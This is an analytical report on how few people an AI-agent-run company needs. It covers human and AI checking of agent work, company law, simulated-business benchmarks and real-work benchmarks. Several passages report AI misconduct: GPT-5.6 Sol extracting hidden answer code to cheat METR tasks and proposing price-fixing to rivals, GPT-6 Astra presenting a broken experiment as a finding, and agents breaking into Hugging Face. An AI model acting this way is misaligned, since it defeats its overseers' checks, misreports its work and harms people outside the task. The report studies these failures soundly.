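The person works just as hard and catches the same number of errors in both cases, but with 60 agents there are ten times as many errors. Assume that 5% of items contain an error and that the person notices nine out of ten errors in the items they check. (Tests on real office work show that actual error rates vary widely from task to task.) An AI checker could look at every item and pass on only those that seem wrong. Suppose it flags 80% of the faulty items, but also 5% of the good ones. The person reviews the flagged items and, if there is time left, samples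 the rest.

| Method | Agents | Errors made a day | Errors found | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person checks everything | 6 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Person checks one item in ten | 60 | 12 | 1.1 | 10.9 |
| AI checks everything, person reviews what it flags | 60 | 12 | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| The same, but the AI checker can't see half of the errors | 60 | 12 | 4.5 | 7.5 |

Sampling multiplies the missed errors by about 90 but may still be worth it. If the checker costs $400 a day, full checking costs nearly $17 per item and sampling costs under $2. Sampling therefore saves $15 per item and lets through about four more errors per hundred items, so it is cheaper overall as long as an average missed error costs less than about $370. At the furniture retailer, that would justify sampling the $30 refunds and fully checking the spring order. A single span for a whole company is therefore misleading,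 and a lean team would have to sort its work by how much a mistake could cost.

AI checking catches many more errors than sampling, but it doesn't remove the limit. In the third row, more than half of the 21 items the AI flags each day are false alarms, and reviewing the flagged items takes 315 of the person's 360 minutes. With about 69 agents, this review would fill the whole day. Beyond that point, a company needs a checker that raises fewer false alarms, or it has to let agents fix flagged items without human review.

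The last row of the table covers a checker that shares the agent's misunderstandings. *How Fast Can an Agent-Run Company Grow?* (Zinner, 2026) describes a fictional firm whose agents connect online shops to their accounting software. The agents copy a published example that puts sales tax in the wrong account. They also base their tests on that example, so the tests pass, and the error stays in many customers' books until an accountant notices it. A checker that started from the accounting rules might have caught it. Using a different company's model as the checker could help, but not if both models learned from the same faulty example.

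### The case for very lean firms

The arithmetic so far leaves out some advantages that agents have as employees. A company can start fifty copies of a good bookkeeping agent in an afternoon, all reading from the same notes, whereas a good human bookkeeper is one person who may resign and take years of knowledge about suppliers with her. A central assumption in Ide and Talamàs is that people can apply what they know only in their own working hours, while a firm can use a model on as many computers as it can rent. Hiring, training and passing on information take up much of a large company's time, so firms that need less of these could grow without hiring many people.

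People may not have to organize the agents. Ethan Mollick, who teaches management at Wharton, had expected that groups of agents would need to be designed as carefully as a company to work well. In *The Dot and the Swarm* (Mollick, 2026), he admits that he was wrong and that AI can learn to organize work too. Having AI organize the work reduces the time people spend assigning it, but not the time they spend checking it.

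A drawback of copying an agent is that its mistakes are copied too. If an agent misunderstands a new tax rule, all fifty of its copies will make the same mistake, whereas fifty human bookkeepers would probably make different mistakes, and some would get the rule right. Zinner points out that this matters to insurers, who can easily price many small independent errors but may have to pay for one shared error everywhere at once. A lean company may have to hold more money in reserve than an ordinary firm with the same average error rate.

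### The case for slow change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organizational change will do more to determine how fast society is transformed. If clinical trials delay new medicines, they want to know how to make the trials faster, and they do not defend existing arrangements for their own sake. They also consider AI transformative. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's original 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls even electricity and the internet "normal" technologies.

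They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had agents write research papers, expert reviewers firmly rejected the results. Much of running a company is open-ended. A test can show at once whether a program works, but the furniture retailer won't learn until August whether it ordered too many benches in February.

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) supports the same conclusion for the whole economy, using a theoretical model in which automation produces data that make further automation possible. In the model, even when machines eventually take over every task, the share that people do falls as a power law, so each halving takes longer than the last. If the share were inversely proportional to time and stood at 20% after five years, it would reach 10% after ten years, 5% after twenty and 2.5%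 after forty. Automation can still be fast in the early years.

The argument about organizations is strongest for companies that already exist. *The Organizational AI Gap* (Mollick, 2026) reports that, according to executives, a few teams of two or three people in almost every company have become ten to a hundred times more productive. These figures are impressions, not measurements. The teams have caused political infighting instead of a productivity boom because they do work that belongs to other departments. A new company has no other departments, so three founders with agents avoid most of this trouble.

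They can't avoid all of it, because their customers, banks and suppliers are organizations too and may be slow to deal with a company that has almost no staff. The two cases conflict less than they seem to, because the case for lean firms is mainly about when the first one will appear, and the case for slow change is mainly about when they will become common.

### Below, beside or between the staff

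In *The future of the firm*, an essay published on OpenAI's site in October 2026, OpenAI employees Asirvatham and Mokski dispute the idea that the use of more capable AI must wait until companies reorganize. They describe three places where AI could enter a company. They say the views are their own, not OpenAI's. According to PyTorchKR's Korean summary, the essay relies on existing economic research and presents no new data.

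AI may work under the staff, with every employee managing a group of agents. In the essay's example, an accountant named Jace has agents that do the spreadsheets while he does something like his former boss's job. His team doesn't shrink, because the rest of the company has become more productive and needs more accounting. According to the essay, this outcome requires that people still add something to the work and that customers want much more of it. If AI does 90% of Jace's work, the company needs ten times as much accounting to keep his whole team working the same hours.

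AI may instead work beside the staff, taking over the job of a whole team under an existing manager. Headcount can then fall, although the people who stay have broader jobs. Or AI may work between executives and workers, gathering information from below and sending instructions down, which would centralize decisions. Leavitt and Whisler predicted a similar change in 1958, but with computers and specialists in the role described here for AI.

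Only the arrangement with AI beside the staff leads directly to a lean-team company. If agents work below the staff, the company may remain at the first claim on the ladder for as long as demand keeps growing. If they work in the middle, it may lose managers but keep everyone else. Asirvatham and Mokski expect some of each arrangement, leading to many more small firms and some giant holding companies built on AI.

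The essay's most interesting argument is that broader AI is harder to build but easier to adopt. Employees have to learn a narrow tool and change how they work to use it. An agent that can do a whole team's job can learn how the company works, as a new employee would, and an executive can bring it in without waiting for the staff. If that is right, the slow adoption of today's tools is a poor guide to the adoption of future agents, which might be sudden. But an executive who replaces a team still has to trust the agent with money and customers, and someone still has to check its work. The essay makes a good case that learning to use AI will become less of an obstacle, but a weaker case that trust will too.

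### What the law reserves to people

OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) lists human accountability as one reason people may keep a role even if AI can do many of its tasks. *AI Is the Org*, a commentary on AI-run companies, puts the reason bluntly: "AI does not go to jail." Company law reflects the same concern but requires very few people.

| Company | Fewest people the law requires |
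|---|---|
| Delaware corporation | One director, who may own all the shares and hold every office |
| British private company | One director, who may own all the shares |
| American company listed on the New York Stock Exchange | Four: three independent directors for the audit committee, and a chief executive, who can't count as independent |
| Delaware limited liability company | One contact for official messages, who need not own or manage it |

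Delaware's General Corporation Law requires every director to be a "natural person", meaning a human being. Britain's Companies Act 2006 allows companies to serve as directors but requires at least one to be a natural person aged 16 or over. Since November 2025, new directors in Britain have also had to prove their identity to the companies registry. An AI agent could do all of a director's reading and drafting but couldn't legally be a director.

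People also have to vouch for the accounts. In Britain a director signs them on the board's behalf, and any director who knowingly or recklessly approves accounts that break the rules commits an offence. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify each annual and quarterly report. An officer who willfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison.

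These rules set a minimum number of people but mostly don't specify how much work they must do. Neither Delaware nor Britain limits how many boards one person may join. Somebody who spent four hours a month on each company could direct 40 agent-run companies as a full-time job, so each company would use one-fortieth of a full-time person. The practical limit comes from the risk to that person. A British director must exercise independent judgement and reasonable care, and one who signs whatever an agent produces risks breaching both duties. Careful directors will want to check enough of the work to feel safe signing, and the time that takes determines how many companies they can take on.

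A company that employs people has further duties. Even a zero-person company might have packers, and the AI-run shops in live trials have had human staff. Under Britain's health and safety law, an employer must appoint a competent person to help it comply, and prosecutors can charge a director whose neglect contributed to an offence. In the United States, if a company deducts tax from wages and willfully fails to pay it to the government, the tax authorities can pursue the person responsible for payroll. The European Union's data protection rules let people demand that a human review certain important decisions that a machine made alone, which can include rejecting a job applicant. An AI agent may prepare all of this work, but a person has to be available to take it over.

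When an agent causes harm, courts look for a company or a person to hold liable. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, alleging that the company had endangered the public by building AI without safeguards. Limited liability usually protects a company's owners from its debts, so a customer harmed by a company with few employees and few assets may win a lawsuit and still collect nothing. This is one reason legislators may ask such companies to hold capital or insurance instead of employing more people.

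### A company without members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that American law already lets software control a company that has no members. His method uses the limited liability company, whose founders can write most of its rules themselves. A founder sets up the company as its only member, adopts an operating agreement that requires the company to follow a particular program's output, transfers money or property to the company, and then resigns. The program never becomes a legal person, but the company is one and can own property, make contracts and sue under the program's control.

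The resignation is the weak point, because under the uniform act mentioned earlier, a company that has had no members for 90 days must dissolve. Bayern relies partly on New York's law, which lets the operating agreement set a different period. Another version of the argument doesn't need a grace period, because the founder creates two companies and makes each the only member of the other, so neither is ever without a member.

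Matthew Scherer, in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), rejects Bayern's view that existing statutes give software this kind of independence. Lynn LoPucki, in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), accepts that Bayern's method works but considers it dangerous. He expects companies without human controllers to do best in crime, because there is nobody to imprison, and doubts that states competing for incorporation business would stop them.

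Scherer's side is more convincing about how a court would probably act. A judge dealing with two companies that own each other and answer to nobody has many ways to find a responsible person, starting with whoever set them up. A memberless company would also have practical problems. For example, American banks generally have to identify at least one individual who controls a company before opening its first account. LoPucki's concern is more serious for a company that avoids courts and banks, which it might do by holding cryptocurrency and hiring people online.

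Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against granting legal personhood to AI. A bill introduced in Ohio in September 2025 would go further by barring AI systems from owning property or serving as a company's director, officer or manager. The Delaware and Argentine proposals would give AI a much larger role in management but still require a human representative. Even Ohio's bill would allow a lean-team company, since its few people could serve as its directors, officers and managers while agents did the work.

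## Tests in simulated companies

The number of people a company needs depends partly on how long agents can work before something goes badly wrong. Economists have to assume a length of time in their models, but researchers can measure it, within limits, by putting an agent in charge of a simulated business. Nobody loses real money when the agent fails, and the researchers can rerun the same year with another AI model.

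### How a simulation works

*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent ¥100,000 (roughly $14,000) and one simulated year to run up to four online stores. The agent has 18 tools for tasks such as looking up product categories, messaging suppliers, setting prices and shipping orders. Nearly every action uses part of a simulated ten-hour working day. Checking the bank balance takes 10 minutes, and writing to a supplier takes 30. Each morning the program charges for staff and storage, calculates what customers bought the day before and processes deliveries and returns. The score is the money the agent has at the end of the year, not counting the value of unsold stock.

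*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) simulates customers with a formula. The expected number of orders for a product is proportional to (*p*/*r*)^(−*ε*), where *p* is the price, *r* is a reference price and *ε* measures how sensitive buyers are to price. If *ε* is 3, charging 10% more than the reference price loses about a quarter of the orders. Demand also depends on the time of year and the store's rating. The agent never sees the formula, so it has to work out from its own sales how customers respond.

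A year of work produces more text than a model can process at once. In E-Commerce Bench, the program deletes the oldest part of the record whenever it gets too long, but the agent can keep up to 20 notes that the program never deletes. If a supplier cheats the agent in March, the agent will probably have no record of it in October unless it made a note.

### From office tasks to whole businesses

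TheAgentCompany, an early benchmark from December 2024, gave agents office tasks as employees of a simulated software company. The best agent at first completed 24% of the tasks, and *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) puts the best result on the same benchmark at 30%. Both figures come from models that are now long out of date. The tasks were also independent, so a mistake in one did not make the next harder.

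In a business, mistakes accumulate. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave agents $500 and a vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The agents ordered stock by emailing wholesalers, and a language model wrote the wholesalers' replies. Each step was easy, but every model failed in some runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs, the highest of any model, but its worst run ended with $476. In its shortest run, it tried to stock the machine before its order had arrived, misread the rule about bankruptcy and declared the business closed. When the simulator kept charging the $2 daily fee, the model tried to contact the FBI. Such failures did not coincide with the agent's memory filling up, so a larger memory alone would probably not have prevented them.

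The successor test runs for a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Its developer, Andon Labs, estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000 in that year. In a version with three competing machines, Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Competition makes money harder to earn, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

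In YC-Bench, the agent is the chief executive of a startup with eight employees and $200,000. It chooses contracts, assigns staff to them and decides when to move the clock forward. Completing a contract earns the client's trust, which reduces the work on that client's later contracts, but also permanently raises the pay of everyone who worked on it. About a third of the clients are dishonest. After the agent accepts one of their contracts, the work at least triples, which makes the deadline nearly impossible to meet.

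Of the 12 models tested, three finished with more than $1 million on average, led by Claude Opus 4.6 with $1.27 million. Seven finished with less than they started with. Gemini 3 Flash did better by consistently following a mediocre routine than Claude Sonnet 4.6 did by making a good plan and abandoning it. Sonnet wrote itself a rule to take one task at a time, accepted four on the next turn, and went bankrupt in two of its three runs. Gemini wrote down almost nothing and put all eight employees on every task it accepted, much like the crude hard-coded strategy used for comparison. It failed all 12 dishonest contracts it took but still averaged $394,000.

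### Wholesale and online shops

*Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) simulates a cross-border wholesale business using real Alibaba listings. The agent starts with $80,000 and has to find suppliers, obtain approvals for each country, allow for freight and tariffs, and answer buyers' questions while its competitors change their prices. Fifteen models each ran the business ten times. The average final worth of the business ranged from $20,856 under MiniMax M2.5 to $188,488 under Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 51% of all runs lost money.

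MiniMax M2.5 paid an average of $51,750 in fines for trading without the required approvals, nearly two-thirds of its starting capital. In one run it charged the same price in every country, and 98 of its 142 orders cost more to supply than they brought in. Doing one part of the job well did not guarantee success overall. Claude Opus 4.8 turned 84% of buyers' inquiries into sales but came seventh, while Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 57%. A company that chose an agent based on a customer service test could therefore end up with a poor manager.

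Results on E-Commerce Bench were similarly uneven. GPT-5.6 Sol did best of 18 models, finishing with an average of ¥1.43 million, although 18% of its purchasing money went to fraudulent suppliers. Claude Opus 4.7 bargained best and lost almost nothing to fraud, but finished with ¥259,000. Ten of the 90 runs ended in bankruptcy.

### One bankruptcy, day by day

Four of those ten bankruptcies were by the weakest model, Qwen3.5-Plus. Fan and colleagues trace one of them from the first day.

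| Date | Bank balance | Units in warehouse | Storage cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1 | ¥100,000 | 0 | ¥0 |
| January 3 | ¥65,101 | 0 | ¥0 |
| January 22 | ¥29,070 | 1,028 | ¥74 |
| April 1 | ¥18,892 | 1,637 | ¥251 |
| May 1 | ¥15 | 1,570 | ¥426 |
| May 9 | −¥6,286 | 1,528 | ¥428 |
| May 11 | −¥3,968 | 291 | ¥57 |

On January 1 the agent opened four stores, the maximum, before it had sold anything. Running them cost about ¥380 a day. It spent a third of its money on stock the next day, and about three-fifths over the whole of January. It placed half of its 24 purchase orders with fraudulent suppliers, at inflated prices.

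The agent sold 1,428 units in 130 days, or about 11 a day. At that rate, the stock it held on May 1 would have lasted until late September. Storage fees rise the longer goods remain unsold, so the average unit cost nearly four times as much to store in May as in January. By then, running the stores and storing the stock cost about ¥800 a day, and the agent would have had to earn about ¥73 on each unit sold to cover that.

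The balance fell below zero on May 2. A run ends after ten consecutive days below zero. The agent waited until the day before that limit to close three stores and sell off their stock, which raised too little money. The company had been in trouble since January, and no shock in the spring caused the failure. The company had enough cash to survive until May.

Qwen3.5-Plus wrote no notes in any of its five runs. Stronger models also run out of cash. GPT-5.5 went bankrupt on day 17 in two of its runs because it had to pay for stock about two weeks before it could receive any money from sales. Its other three runs went so well that it still came third on average.

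These simulations test something close to a zero-person company, because nobody can step in. A person who checked the accounts for ten minutes a week would probably have stopped the agent from buying more stock in February. A lean-team company where someone does check the accounts could therefore survive some mistakes that are fatal in a simulation.

### Compared with people and simple programs

A score in simulated money is easier to judge if we know how people or ordinary software do in the same business. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with a standard stock-control formula, which needs no language model. Each ran 20 vending machines for 180 days.

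| Test | Starting money | Best model's average | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench | $500 | $2,218 | One person: $844 |
| MerchantBench | ¥3,000 | ¥59,460 | Three people: ¥217,610; simple rules: ¥24,480 |
| Business Arena | $80,000 | $188,488 | Best programmed strategy: $436,195 |
| AutoVend | ¥40,000 | ¥309,350 | Stock-control formula: ¥210,970 |

The person in Vending-Bench played for five hours and got through only 67 simulated days, so that result is a weak human baseline. MerchantBench is a better comparison, though it tested only three people, because they had never run an online shop and still made nearly four times as much as the best agent. They accepted a lower profit margin and handled about five times as many orders. Effort alone does not explain their lead, because in one setup GPT-5.6 Sol used its tools almost as often as they did but got only a tenth as many orders.

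The scaffold also made a large difference. The best agent in MerchantBench was Qwen3.7-Max in a scaffold with built-in planning and memory. In a simpler scaffold, the same model made only ¥20,660.

The best strategy in Business Arena used only information that the agents could see, but its writers had built the market and knew what mattered in it. Its score therefore indicates what is possible rather than what an ordinary trader would earn.

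AutoVend, from October 2026, tested the newest models. GPT-6.1 Sol beat the formula in all three runs, and the other four models never did. Most of those four are their developers' cheaper models, so their results don't show what the best agents can do. A run by GPT-6.1 Sol used about $240 of computing and made a simulated profit of about ¥270,000, so the cost of AI was not an obstacle.

Agents seem to learn little from running a business. In 13 of AutoVend's 15 runs, assets grew more slowly late in the run than early on, although changes in weather and stock may partly explain this. GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send out four batches of a product that the warehouse didn't have, corrected the mistake, and then tried the same four batches again five days later. In E-Commerce Bench, 16 of the 18 models tended to pay honest suppliers more on repeat orders than they would have if the same prices had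 come in random order. An employer would worry about a new employee who learned this slowly, though a better scaffold might solve part of the problem by keeping records for the agent.

### A company made of agents

In the tests so far, one agent makes all the decisions. *MiniCorp* (Zeng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) simulates the inside of a company as well. Several agents with permanent roles and access to different information discuss what to do, and their decisions affect a simulated market in which competitors respond. Zeng and colleagues describe a company that runs itself as the "last mile" toward general AI for businesses. It requires what they call organizational autonomy, meaning that agents set the company's direction and keep it profitable as well as completing tasks.

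In the experiments, the agents coordinated across roles and adapted to the market. When they had explicit long-term guidance, they also kept experimenting with advertising despite weak early returns. In a lean-team company, the owners give that guidance, so this result supports the idea of a lean-team company more than that of a company that runs itself.

MiniCorp is also meant to produce data for training agents. Real companies rarely share their internal messages, and their records can't show what would have happened after a different decision. In MiniCorp, researchers can return to a saved moment and try another choice. Agents trained this way may learn tricks that work only in the simulator, so Zeng and colleagues check whether the simulated market as a whole reacts to decisions as studies have found real markets do.

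### Beating the simulator instead of the market

Agents can exploit flaws in a simulator even without training in it. When a language model plays the suppliers, as in Vending-Bench, a persuasive agent may talk it into selling below cost. In E-Commerce Bench, fixed rules decide every price and a language model only writes the messages. If the model misstates a price, the program rejects the deal. The benchmark also uses invented names for sales events, because an agent that recognized China's largest shopping festival could set prices from memory.

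An agent that can run its own programs might also look for the answers in the simulator's files. Pan and colleagues prevent this by giving the agent a restricted account that cannot open the simulator's code or database. They also tested several shortcuts, such as buying only the cheapest products, charging extreme prices and sending every customer a generic reply. Sensible behavior earned more than neglect or shortcuts in all five areas they tested, by $5,600 to $63,600. These tests cover only the tricks the designers thought of, and a capable agent may find others.

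### Scripted customers, fraud and law

Recent simulations include fraud, regulation and changing markets in simplified forms, but even customers are hard to model accurately. Shi and colleagues compared AutoVend's simulated customers with eight weeks of real vending machine sales. Total simulated sales were within 0.7% of the real figure, but the weekly figures for individual machines were off by about 47% on average. They assumed how customers respond to prices and did not test that assumption. An agent that prices well in AutoVend is therefore good at discovering the assumption, and real buyers may behave differently.

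The fraudulent suppliers in E-Commerce Bench follow five scripts, such as delivering too little or charging for a worthless membership. Real fraudsters change their methods when one stops working, and could study a widely used agent to find its weaknesses.

In simulations that include lawbreaking, the only penalty is usually financial. In the Vending-Bench competition, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its rivals and soon charged less than that itself. In the United States, an agreement between competitors to fix prices can be a crime, and a real company could be prosecuted even if the agreement collapsed. A score based on the final bank balance doesn't account for that risk.

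Simulated companies are also simpler than real ones. In YC-Bench, nobody can resign and the agent can't hire anyone. The agents in Business Arena use purpose-built tools, so their scores don't show whether they could manage a real inbox or update a live storefront. Andon Labs has also tested agents outside simulations, and by August 2025 it had installed seven physical vending machines run by agents, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025).

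## Tests on samples of real office and freelance work

Researchers can also give agents work that people have already done for pay and compare the results. These tests don't depend on whether a simulated market behaves like a real one. The best published scores on such tests range from about 16% to about 71%, and much of that difference comes from which work the testers chose and how they counted success.

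### Freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index, the freelance test in Manifold's question about automation rates. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the two organizations collected 550 projects from experienced freelancers on Upwork and kept 240. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three trained evaluators compare an AI agent's files with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as at least as good.

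In October 2025, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues reported that the best agent managed this on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the results from July 2026: 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Fable 5, based on the 218 projects evaluators had judged when the US government restricted access to the model. The two figures are consistent if Fable 5 passed 35 of those 218 projects and then three of the remaining 22, or 38 of 240 in total.

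The agents' budgets and tools also improved over those months. The original limit was $30 of computing per project. In July the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and the agents had a desktop with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent criticized each draft as a demanding client would, and the first revised it. The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore reflects both better models and a better setup. The distinction matters little to a company, which can use both, but it makes the trend a poor measure of progress in the models alone.

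If Fable 5 had used its full $150 budget on every project, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, compared with the average of $633 paid to freelancers per project. Most projects finished under the limit, so the actual cost was lower, but it excludes the time a client would spend checking six deliverables to find the one good one.

An AI judge would make that cheaper, so the Center for AI Safety built one and tuned it to match people's verdicts on four older models. But it passed two to three times as many of the newer models' projects as people did (17.9% for GPT-5.5 and 18.8% for Opus 4.8). For a bathroom renovation, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture from an image generator along with a malformed 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D model in design software to catch this, and agents are still bad at using such software. A company that relies on AI checkers so that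 each person can supervise more agents could have the same problem whenever it upgrades those agents.

Scale Labs' July leaderboard has no model newer than Fable 5, so the best score may well be higher by now. In February, forecasters on Manifold expected the best score to be about 30% by the end of the year.

### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested agents on its own staff's work, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). It scored the results with the checklists it would apply to an employee's work. The top-scoring models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on average. If an employee had submitted the same work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision in every case.

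The agents may have earned much of that 65% on the easier items. For example, they proposed promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to answer that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then reported this as an important finding about the models. An employer would worry more about that mistake than about an untidy chart, because the report looks finished and only someone who checks the set-up will notice the error.

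Epoch dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one at the first attempt. Dropping solved tasks holds down the average score, so a better measure of progress would be the number of tasks that Epoch has handed to AI. So far the only one is making basic charts, which Epoch now partly automates in its daily work.

In November, Hong repeated the exercise with six models for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). The two models in the title lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, but none of the six met the standard for an employee. Epoch is a single small employer with unusually analytical work, so these results are weak evidence of how well the models would do bookkeeping or customer service.

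### GDPval and GDPx

AI scores much higher on OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, than on the Remote Labor Index. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, and other experts compared the AI's result with a professional's without knowing which was which. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professional about 71% of the time. The same model's rate on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5%.

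The kind of work explains that gap better than the pass mark or the length of the tasks. The pass mark can't explain much, since both tests require the AI to do at least as well as a paid person. GDPval's tasks are shorter, averaging about seven hours against 29 for the Remote Labor Index, but agents on the Remote Labor Index do no worse on long projects than on short ones. Most GDPval tasks end in a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides, which a language model can write directly. Many freelance projects end in a video, a 3D model or an architect's drawing, so the agent has to operate specialist software and judge the result. When Scale Labs classified the early failures, 46% involved amateurish quality and 36% involved incomplete work, such as a video that ended too soon.

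Scores on GDPx, a benchmark the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026, are close to those on the Remote Labor Index, but for a different reason. GDPx has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance and cybersecurity, where its designers expect the strongest models to be worth their price. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) call GDPval inadequate for today's models because it predates the wide use of agents. They have a rival benchmark to promote, but GDPval's age is a real weakness. When GDPx launched, the best model scored 12%, and almost every model scored zero in law and finance.

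*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Fable 5.2 had reached 16.4% by November 26. Safety filters lower these scores because they block some requests in biology, cybersecurity and AI alignment research. The designers also wanted tasks that current models would usually fail, so low scores partly reflect that aim and don't measure the share of legal or financial work that AI can do.

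| Test | Kind of work | What the score counts | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects, many of them visual | Projects at least as good as the freelancer's | 15.8% (July 2026) |
| Epoch AI's tasks | Research, analysis and design at one employer | Checklist items met | 65%, with no task fully acceptable (October 2026) |
| GDPval | Office documents from 44 occupations | Comparisons the AI wins or ties | About 71% for GPT-5.2 (December 2025) |
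| GDPx | Difficult specialist tasks | Average score; law and finance are pass or fail | 19.3% (November 2026) |

In the Epoch AI row, the same work scores 65% with partial credit and zero if only finished work counts. Partial credit is a fair measure of how much an agent can help a person who will finish the job, which is the first claim on the ladder. The share of finished work is more relevant to a lean-team company, where agents have to complete most transactions themselves.

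### METR's time horizon

METR measures tasks by how long they take people, which puts work of very different lengths on one scale. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives each agent's time horizon at 50% and 80% reliability.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR arrives at these figures. Its suite has 228 tasks related to software engineering, each with a program that scores the result. Engineers make about four timed attempts at a typical task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For 29% of the tasks this gave no valid time, so METR used an expert's figure. Each agent then attempts the tasks repeatedly, and METR fits a curve in which the probability of success *p* falls as the human time *t* rises:

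log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* × log₂ *t*

Here *α* reflects the agent's ability and *β* reflects how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. At 50% success the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(*α*/*β*). The calculation does not use the time the agent takes. A 12-hour horizon means that the agent completes about half of the software tasks that would take an engineer 12 hours, not that anyone can leave it alone for 12 hours.

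GPT-4, from 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's suite had few tasks hard enough to separate the best models. In METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), 50% horizons were four to six times as long as 80% horizons. The Mythos preview that METR tested in May had an 80% horizon of just over 3 hours. If that ratio still held, its 50% horizon was roughly 12 to 19 hours.

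Cheating then made the measurements less certain. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited flaws in the test more often than any public model METR had evaluated in the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. An employer would face a similar problem with an agent that learned to pass the company's checks without doing the work.

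In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported the update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and in the full title they also described these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". That month METR (2026) also judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results are easy to verify.

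From 2019 the horizon doubled about every seven months, and more recently about every four. But some doublings were harder to achieve than others. Nguyen and Fithian find that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

### From half the time to almost always

No company would let an agent do its invoices if half of them came out wrong. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to convert a 50% horizon into one for higher reliability. It assumes that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, measured in human working time, just as a radioactive atom is equally likely to decay in each minute. The 50% horizon *h* is then the agent's half-life, and the longest task it completes with probability *p*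 is

*t* = *h* × log₂(1/*p*)

In January 2026 Cotra's median forecast for the best 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and by March she thought it much too low. With a 24-hour horizon, the formula gives these lengths:

| Required success rate | Longest task, in human working time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24 hours |
| 80% | 7 hours 44 minutes |
| 90% | 3 hours 39 minutes |
| 95% | 1 hour 47 minutes |
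| 99% | 21 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2 minutes |

If an agent did as well at the furniture retailer's work as at METR's software tasks, it would get about ten of the week's 4,000 messages and ledger entries wrong, assuming each would take a person five minutes. If a spring order takes a buyer two eight-hour days, the agent would get it right only 63% of the time. Agents could therefore take over short, routine work long before they take over larger jobs, even though the larger jobs also contain many short steps.

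To complete tasks of a given length 99% of the time, an agent needs a 50% horizon 69 times as long as those tasks. Going from 50% to 99% success takes about six doublings of the horizon, or two years if it doubles every four months and three and a half if it doubles every seven. So an agent may succeed at a task half the time years before a business can depend on it.

### Whether the failure rate is constant

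A constant rate does not fit the evidence very well. Under the formula, the 80% horizon would be about a third as long as the 50% horizon, but METR measured it at a quarter to a sixth. If METR's fitted curve held at high reliability, an agent with a 50% horizon of 24 hours would have a 99% horizon of only about 4 to 15 minutes. This is also an extrapolation, because METR warned that its data were too limited to measure horizons confidently even at 95%.

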